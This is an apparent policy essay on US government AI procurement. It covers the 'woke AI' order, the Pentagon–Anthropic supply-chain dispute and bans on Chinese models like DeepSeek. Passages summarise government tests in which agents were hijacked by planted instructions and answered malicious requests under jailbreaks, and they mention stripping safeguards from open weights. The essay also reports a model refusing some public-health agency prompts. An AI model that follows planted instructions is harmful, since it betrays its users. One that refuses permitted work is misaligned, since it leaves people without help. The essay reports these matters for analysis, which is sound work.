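The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, but since 2025 the federal government has set rules on political bias in the AI models it buys for its own use. In 2026 the Pentagon also dropped Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, and barred Pentagon contractors from dealing with the company. Officials could defend both actions by saying that the government was only acting as a customer. Customers can choose a product without holding a vote or a hearing, so this defense, if it works, would excuse a large share of the choices that states make about AI.

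### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only large language models whose developers have followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
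- **Ideological neutrality.** The model does not bend its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements, though it made them for other races. A chatbot said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example matches Google's Gemini, which Google stopped from drawing people in February 2024, well before the order.

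A rule against these failures would have support far beyond one party, but the order is not neutral. It names a dogma of the left and none of the right, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are both political slogans and subjects of academic research. One official might judge a model's summary of studies on hiring discrimination to be truth-seeking, while another might judge that it breaks the rule.

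### What a vendor must disclose

The order left the details to the White House budget office. Its director sent agencies their instructions on 11 December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every agency that invites bids for a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

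An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation), the kinds of answers that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with another government's rules, which could include China's or the EU's. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

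The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read literally, the order would permit a model with a declared political slant. Most of the evidence also comes from the vendor. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves and for giving too little attention to existing contracts.

An agency must give a vendor a reasonable time to correct a violation. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

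The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

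However, the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government terminates for cause, the vendor owes at most 25 per cent of the affected order for removing the model. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

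Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. That is a better rule than most buyers have for models that change after purchase, although it depends on the vendor noticing the change.

The process behind these rules was fairly open. The order, the guidance and the clause are all public, and the GSA changed its text in response to two rounds of comments. But the clause does not define bias or set a pass mark, so a vendor cannot know in advance how much bias would lose it the contract.

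### How far the leading models lean

*The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 Washington Post test of leading models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to give neutral answers to policy questions most of the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers to the vast majority of them. Frazier and Reddie don't describe how the Post chose its questions or judged the answers, and other tests show that both choices can change the result.

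One way to measure a model's neutrality is to ask the public. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, showed about 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents rated the answers as more neutral. Readers' perceptions matter for trust, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to a reader who has the facts wrong.

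Another method is to send a model matched requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and compare how well it handles each. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts and a model grading the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Llama 4 in 66 per cent. Anthropic was grading its competitors, which is a reason for caution, though its own models did not come first. GPT-5 did much better here than its successor did in the Post's test. The models are different, but the tests also ask different questions, and a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when a user asks which policy is better.

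Older studies often gave models a political questionnaire and made them pick an option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models answered differently when they could respond in their own words, and that small changes in wording could also change the answers. The Swiss study of models from five countries likewise found them progressive on abstract principles and more centrist on practical questions.

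The mix of topics on a test also affects the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leans left in 70 per cent of its answers on social issues and 30 per cent of its answers on taxes and trade, and is neutral in the rest. On a test with 40 social questions and 10 economic ones, it leans left in 31 of 50 answers, so it fails a rule that requires neutral answers most of the time. With 10 social questions and 40 economic ones, it leans left in 19 and passes. The leftward lean has appeared in enough different tests that it is probably real, but a percentage from any one of them is a weak basis for ending a contract.

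### Neutral in aim, effect or treatment

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a state neutral between its citizens' ways of life, and their distinctions apply quite well to AI models. Rawls separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Alan Patten later proposed neutrality of treatment, which means that a state accommodates rival views to the same degree.

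A model is neutral in aim if its developer did not set out to favour a side. The executive order mostly uses this standard, because it forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*. Developers can meet this standard, and documents such as the system prompt provide some evidence of their intentions. But a developer with no political aims can still produce a slanted model if the training text leans one way or most of the people who rated the model's answers shared an outlook. So a developer could comply fully with this part of the order and still produce a model that gives the results the Post found.

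Neutrality of effect would require a model's answers to help no side more than another. Rawls thought a state could not achieve this in practice, and it is no easier for a model. A correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism hurts some campaigners and helps others. An answer that avoided this effect would have to be vague or false, which the truth-seeking principle rules out. Agencies also have no way to trace how millions of answers change votes.

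Neutrality of treatment is the most promising kind. A model is neutral in this sense if it gives people on each side of a dispute the same quality of help, in the same tone and with the same willingness to answer. Tests with paired prompts can measure this. Frazier and Reddie suggest something similar for polarised issues, where they want a model to state the strongest version of each side without regularly settling the question in one direction. They also propose scoring models against citizens' panels. Testers have to count refusals too, since a model that declined to discuss abortion with anyone would treat both sides alike without helping either.

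Somebody still has to decide which questions a model should treat as contested. Citizens disagree about whether the death penalty is wrong because their values differ, so a model should present both views. Whether it deters murder is a factual question, and a model should say that the evidence is weak. Historians don't dispute that the Holocaust happened, and it isn't a matter of values, so a model should not treat deniers as an equal side. Most cases are harder to sort, and whoever sorts them makes a political decision. The government could publish its list of contested topics for comment but keep the exact test prompts secret, so that vendors could dispute the list without being able to train on the test. The GSA's clause gives vendors nothing that specific to dispute.

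### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to the terms on which Anthropic sold Claude and did not accuse the model of political slant in its answers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both sides accept that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They also accept that Anthropic had a Top Secret security clearance and, from July 2025, an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years.

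That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept by 5 pm on 27 February. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The same day Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

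On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon's main reason is that people who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces fight. On this view, Congress and the courts already decide which weapons and kinds of surveillance are lawful, and an unelected software company should not add further limits. Hegseth said that other vendors had never asked for such a veto. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical tool. A commander might have to work out mid-operation whether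 the supplier's terms allowed the next step. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At the appeal hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

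Anthropic's main reason for its two limits is that it knows what its model can't do. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. It also argued that giving up the two limits would betray its founding purpose. The company accepted that the military makes military decisions, and had already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The refusals at the public health agency came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix them. Amodei repeatedly offered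 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon has the better case on the contract itself. Anthropic may be right about surveillance law, but in a democracy, fixing the law is usually the legislature's job, and a supplier's terms protect citizens only until the government finds a supplier without them. Anthropic was equally entitled to refuse the sale. Whether the Pentagon could treat that refusal as a threat to national security is a separate question.

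### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. A district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the wider measures and to a label issued under a defence procurement statute. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the label issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

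| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court | Three judges declined to suspend the label during the case |
| 27 August | District court | Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court | The judges upheld the label by two votes to one |
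| 13 October | Appeals court | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken the procurement statute. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three measures. It had first claimed that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a backdoor, then accepted that no such access existed and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust, based partly on the company's dealings with the press. Lin also found that the government's conduct did not fit a fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

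The appeals court gave much more weight to the military's judgment. In April it weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 act covers, and that Hegseth had stayed within the act and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

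The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore entered December with one court's judgment in its favour and another's against it, under different laws. Meanwhile, civilian agencies were buying Claude again despite Trump's February order. On 27 October the GSA announced a new deal with a 40 per cent discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

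### The government as a customer

One could defend both the neutrality rule and the Pentagon's decision by comparing them to ordinary purchases. Any buyer may say what a product must do and reject any that don't do it. A purchase binds only the buyer and the seller, so a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere, and citizens can still use any chatbot they like at home. On this view, taxpayers can complain that the government got poor value for money, but not that it had no right to choose.

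In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a statute that told a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when awarding grants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the government may use criteria in competitive funding that it could not use in a law directly restricting speech. On that reasoning, an agency may prefer a model that gives even-handed answers, just as it may prefer one that answers quickly. But O'Connor treated decency as one consideration among several, and warned that the result might differ if officials used subsidies to penalise disfavoured views.

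A government also has less freedom than a private customer to drop a supplier for its speech. A café owner may stop buying from a baker who criticised her in the newspaper, but a government spends public money, some of it collected from its critics. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who often criticised its board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, though the government can still win if its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

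The claim that a purchase binds nobody else is the weakest part of the argument. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. It held that Congress may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

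Whether the neutrality rule affects the public depends largely on how vendors comply. Anthropic has built separate models for national security customers, so a company can sell the government one version and the public another. If a vendor only writes a special system prompt for federal offices, the rule affects only those offices. But the executive order concerns how developers build their models, and the GSA's clause also covers training. If retraining one shared model is cheaper than maintaining two, a federal contract could change the answers that everyone gets, including people abroad who have no vote in American elections. The government spends roughly three-quarters of a trillion dollars a year on contracts, so it can exert this kind of pressure without passing a law. Nobody has shown that the order has had this effect, and the GSA's softer wording makes it less likely.

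Citizens cannot always avoid the AI systems the government buys. Frazier and Reddie mention a partnership between the Los Angeles Superior Court and an AI company for summaries, research and drafting. A litigant can't take her case to a court that uses a different model. The budget office's guidance requires a channel for users to report biased answers, but here the user is a court employee, and the litigant may never learn that a model summarised her evidence. The court's choice affects her much as a rule would, so she has the same claim to reasons and a way to object.

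The Pentagon went further still when Hegseth told its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether, which no ordinary customer can do. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to pick another vendor, and Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts what the government did with simply winding down the relationship. Anthropic estimated that cancellations could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The government could also regulate the company, as it did in June with its export order on two Claude models. Lawyers at HSF Kramer see the label and the export order as parts of one policy.

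The Supreme Court has recognised that a refusal to buy can be a punishment. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), a state would not buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. Wisconsin said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court found that the state was regulating them by trying to deter lawbreaking, and that only federal authorities could impose that penalty. *Gould* concerned the division of power between Washington and the states, so it doesn't decide Anthropic's case, but it suggests a sensible test. A government is no longer acting as a customer if its refusal to buy makes sense only as a way to change what a company does for other people, or to make an example of it. By this test, cancelling Anthropic's contract and keeping Claude out of military systems are a customer's decisions, but the ban on unrelated business is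 not.

Value for money is also a poor guide to most of these decisions. Anthropic's earlier deal gave agencies Claude for $1 a user, and Google was offering Gemini for 47 cents an agency. At those prices nearly any model looks like good value, and the real cost comes later, when staff depend on the product and the discount ends. Officials also can't use price to decide how a model should answer a question about abortion, or whether a supplier should have a say over surveillance. They have to settle those questions on other grounds and defend their answers in public.

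Punishing a supplier for its views can also make the government a worse buyer. Lin found that the Pentagon's distrust rested largely on Anthropic's public criticism, and the company's public statements included a warning that its own product was not safe for certain uses. If such statements can count as evidence of a security risk, other suppliers have a reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses, and procurement officers will know less about what they are buying.

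## Bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, but governments more often exclude AI suppliers for being foreign. Since early 2025 their usual target has been DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store. By the end of the month, Italy had acted against the app and Texas had banned it from state devices.

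People who use DeepSeek's app or website send their questions to the company's servers. But its R1 model has open weights, so a hospital with enough computers can run it offline, and an American cloud company can run it for customers without sending anything to China. The early bans mostly concerned the app, while the restrictions that US officials discussed in 2026 mostly concern the weights. A good reason to restrict one may not justify restricting the other.

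### Measures against the app

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order set no end date. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek later promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings about made-up answers, and the authority closed its separate case in January 2026.

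The Garante had good reason to ask where DeepSeek stores user data. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, the company keeps prompts, answers, account details and device data on servers in China, where intelligence laws give the authorities access to companies' data.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app on 15 February 2025, after the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, and had passed their prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped passing on the prompts, wrote a Korean privacy policy and gave users a way to keep their conversations out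 of its training data. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to the transfers to China themselves. EU law lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data will have essentially the same protection there, and Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown this. In May 2025 she asked it to meet the conditions or withdraw its app from German stores, and it did neither. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The companies had to consider her report but did not have to remove the app, and neither announced a removal in the following months. Her objection is harder to meet than the Korean one, because revising DeepSeek's privacy policy would not change what data Chinese law lets the authorities demand.

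Governments have been strictest with their own staff. Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, for fear that information would leak to China. Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered federal agencies on 4 February to remove DeepSeek's products, and by the middle of the month New York and Virginia had followed Texas with similar bans. DeepSeek can't end these bans by changing its app, and they have tended to spread. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned the public about four more Chinese chatbots in November 2025, and a US defence law passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

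Bans on official devices need the least justification of any of these measures. They leave private citizens free to use DeepSeek, and the files a civil servant might paste into it contain other people's information.

### US plans for companies that use Chinese models

In July 2026 US officials turned their attention to private companies. Cooper (2026), summarising a CNBC report for Engadget, wrote that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models, which many had adopted to cut costs. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes officials looking for ways to discourage use of the models without banning them, such as procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings.

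The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. That list restricts what Americans may export to a company, so it is a poor tool for controlling what they download from one. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, is already on the list. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models anyway.

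There was still no general ban in mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering two narrower measures:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would keep the models of ten Chinese developers out of the Pentagon. It would also cover "derivative models", including those that someone has made by retraining a listed model or by training on its answers.

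On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation in which they obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The same day, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials were considering a rule that would make companies declare on their websites which Chinese models they use, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Up to then the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI developer over its models, and one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to help people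 search proposed regulations.

### What government tests found

The main public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

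CAISI also tested whether the models could be hijacked while working as agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). It ran each model in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in the material the model handled. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In a separate test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak.

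Later reports changed some of these findings. CAISI published reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026), and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| | DeepSeek's models, September 2025 | Later Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One US model did similar work for 35% less | DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
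| Hijacking | 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow planted instructions | None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2 |
| Malicious requests | Answered 94% under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building attack code |
| Party narratives | Repeated four times as many misleading ones as US models | Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |

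The rows aren't directly comparable, because CAISI changed its tests and its American comparison models over time. But they show that high cost and vulnerability to hijacking are faults of particular models rather than of Chinese models in general. A regulator who had banned Chinese models in 2025 because they were easy to hijack would have needed a new reason to ban GLM-5.2. American closed models still resisted longer than GLM-5.2, however, when CAISI's software searched for new attacks.

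CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in what it finds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 report as proof that relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, though CAISI had tested no foreign models except DeepSeek's. However, CAISI later reported that a DeepSeek model was cheap and a Zhipu model fairly secure, which makes its negative findings about Chinese models easier to believe.

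In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes published the assessment a week after Moonshot released the model. In early 2025, by contrast, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months, as a former State Department official recalls in Just Security. Governments were banning the app during those months, and the public could have judged the bans better if it had seen the results.

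### Which reasons apply to the app and which to the weights

| Reason for exclusion | The app | Weights on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities can demand the data | Yes | No |
| Answers follow the Party's line | Yes | Yes, though the user can retrain the model |
| Attackers can hijack the model | Yes, if it can act for the user | Yes, if it can act for the user |
| Criminals can use the model | Yes, but the company can close accounts | Yes, and nobody can close them |
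| The supplier can cut off access | Yes | Only to later versions |
| The developer copied American models | Harms competitors, not users | Harms competitors, not users |

The strongest objection to the app is that it sends data to China, but this doesn't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, runs a substantially retrained version of Qwen on its own systems.

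The political slant that Chinese rules require of developers mostly stays in the model's weights, and weaknesses that are harder to notice may stay there too. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of political training rather than sabotage, but the risk to anyone using the code is the same either way.

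Weak safeguards are a worse problem in a model with downloadable weights than in an app, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing. Britain's institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the resulting danger of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

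A different kind of complaint is that Chinese companies have copied American models. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and three others of training on billions of tokens (fragments of text) taken from American models in breach of those models' terms. If the accusation is true, the injured companies deserve a remedy, and sanctions on the copiers might be one. But training a travel company's chatbot on Claude's output doesn't make the company's customers less safe.

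### The argument for exclusion

A government that wants to keep a product from people who would choose it can argue as follows:

1. The product carries a serious risk.
2. Its users cannot see the risk.
3. The risk reaches people who never chose the product.
4. No milder measure would deal with it.
5. So the state may exclude the product.

This argument is close to Scharpf's test for output legitimacy because it concerns a problem that people cannot solve through their own choices. It is a good argument when all four premises hold, but they rarely all do.

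A serious risk is easiest to show for officials' devices, because a foreign intelligence service has an obvious use for ministry files. For private users of the app, the regulators relied on what Chinese authorities could do with the data and had no proof that anyone had read Italian or Korean chats. That is a fair basis for acting, since users would be unlikely to find out if their chats had been read. For locally run weights, the evidence varies by model. Being eight months behind its rivals does not make a chatbot dangerous to its users, so a model's capability is irrelevant here.

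**Users cannot see the risk.** Koreans could not have known about the transfers to Volcano Engine, and a guest who writes to Airbnb's customer service can't tell which model replies. But that is first of all a reason to disclose the risk. If a label can give people the information they need, they can decide for themselves, and this premise no longer supports a ban. Just Security rightly objects that a label is meaningless without public test results. A guest who reads "Contains a Chinese model" still doesn't know whether her passport details are safe.

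**Harm to others.** People type other people's secrets into chatbots, so a doctor's choice of app can expose her patients. Attackers can also hijack AI agents and use them against strangers. The House committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is the most serious harm on the list, but excluding Chinese models from American companies would do little to prevent it, because criminals can use unapproved software and keep copies of the weights.

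A model's political slant can affect people other than its user only by persuading someone, and democracies do not usually treat persuasion as a harm the state may prevent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A state has a stronger case for keeping slanted models out of its own schools and offices.

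**No milder measure.** South Korea's experience is strong evidence against a permanent ban on the DeepSeek app, because a ten-week pause on downloads achieved most of what the regulator wanted. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had worse options because DeepSeek denied being subject to the law, which left little to negotiate. Its order was therefore justified when it was made, though DeepSeek's later dealings with the competition authority are a reason to review it. For model weights, milder measures include hosting them domestically, retraining them, publishing tests and keeping the models out of sensitive work. Companies already do the first two. A general ban would also come late, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

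### Would a domestic product face the same ban?

States have an interest in protecting their own companies, and they can hide it behind a security argument. In July, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused the US of doing this. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who attribute the US plans to fear of losing a monopoly. The suspicion is reasonable, though hypocritical coming from China, which blocks ChatGPT. The House committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, ahead of finding out which models are in use.

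One test for protectionism is whether the state would exclude a domestic product with the same defect. The data protection authorities do fairly well on this test. The Garante stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data for about a month in 2023, and OpenAI also had to answer questions about its legal basis for the processing. ChatGPT is not Italian, but it comes from an allied country and was far more popular than DeepSeek. In 2021 the Korean commission fined Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, for training its chatbot Iruda on people's private messages without proper consent. Kamp's objection to China also has a precedent. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States because of American surveillance law.

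The American plans do worse. If the worry is that criminals can strip the safeguards from Kimi K3, it applies just as much to open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI. CAISI makes this point about open-weight models in general. Excluding only Chinese models would leave the danger in place and reduce competition. If the worry is hijacking, GLM-5.2 might pass a test that some American open-weight model fails.

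A Just Security article proposes a fairer rule, in which the government would set one standard for resistance to hijacking, hidden backdoors and foreign political slant, and any model that met it, American or not, would count as safe. The article argues that probably no current Chinese model would come close. It also calls for the United States to degrade China's AI developers, an aim that a neutral standard can't serve. If officials wrote the standard with that aim, Chinese companies would have good reason to distrust it.

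### A foreign government's power over the supplier

Defenders of exclusion can reply that the comparison leaves out the most important defect, which no domestic company shares. DeepSeek answers to a government that can order it to hand over data or change its product, and that may be hostile to the country where its users live. The US Commerce Department reasoned this way in June 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It held that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and that this made the software's deep access to computers unacceptable however well it worked. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, because of the personal data China could obtain through the app.

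The reply is sound, so a state can fairly treat DeepSeek's app differently from a domestic one. The reply is stronger when the supplier keeps more control. Kaspersky constantly updated its software and TikTok collected data every day, but a model that runs offline sends no data to its supplier and receives no instructions from it. Beijing's influence over it ended with its training, except through planted weaknesses that testers might miss. Nobody has publicly shown such a weakness in a Chinese model, but nobody can rule one out, so it is reasonable to keep the models away from power grids and weapons.

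CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that widespread use of Chinese models also gives Beijing leverage by making other countries dependent on them. There are early signs of this. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. The House committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. But this dependence builds slowly, and a company can prepare for it by keeping a second model ready.

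The danger also varies by user. A Chinese intelligence officer can do very little with a Danish pensioner's chats about gardening. An engineer at a chip manufacturer has much more to lose, and so does a Uyghur exile in Munich whose parents still live in Xinjiang. A rule for the engineer's employer is easier to justify than one for the whole population, and the exile needs a clear warning most of all.

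A government that bans a model because its supplier is under foreign control should apply the rule to every supplier under the same kind of control. The US rule on connected cars of January 2025 comes close, since it covers suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction as a class. But other countries can apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. A 2018 US statute lets the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, and in June 2026 a letter from Washington ended access to two Claude models for every foreign user in one evening. Allies can reasonably trust American courts more than Chinese ones, but they have no vote in either country, which is one reason South Korea is paying for a model of its own.

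## South Korea's contest for a national model

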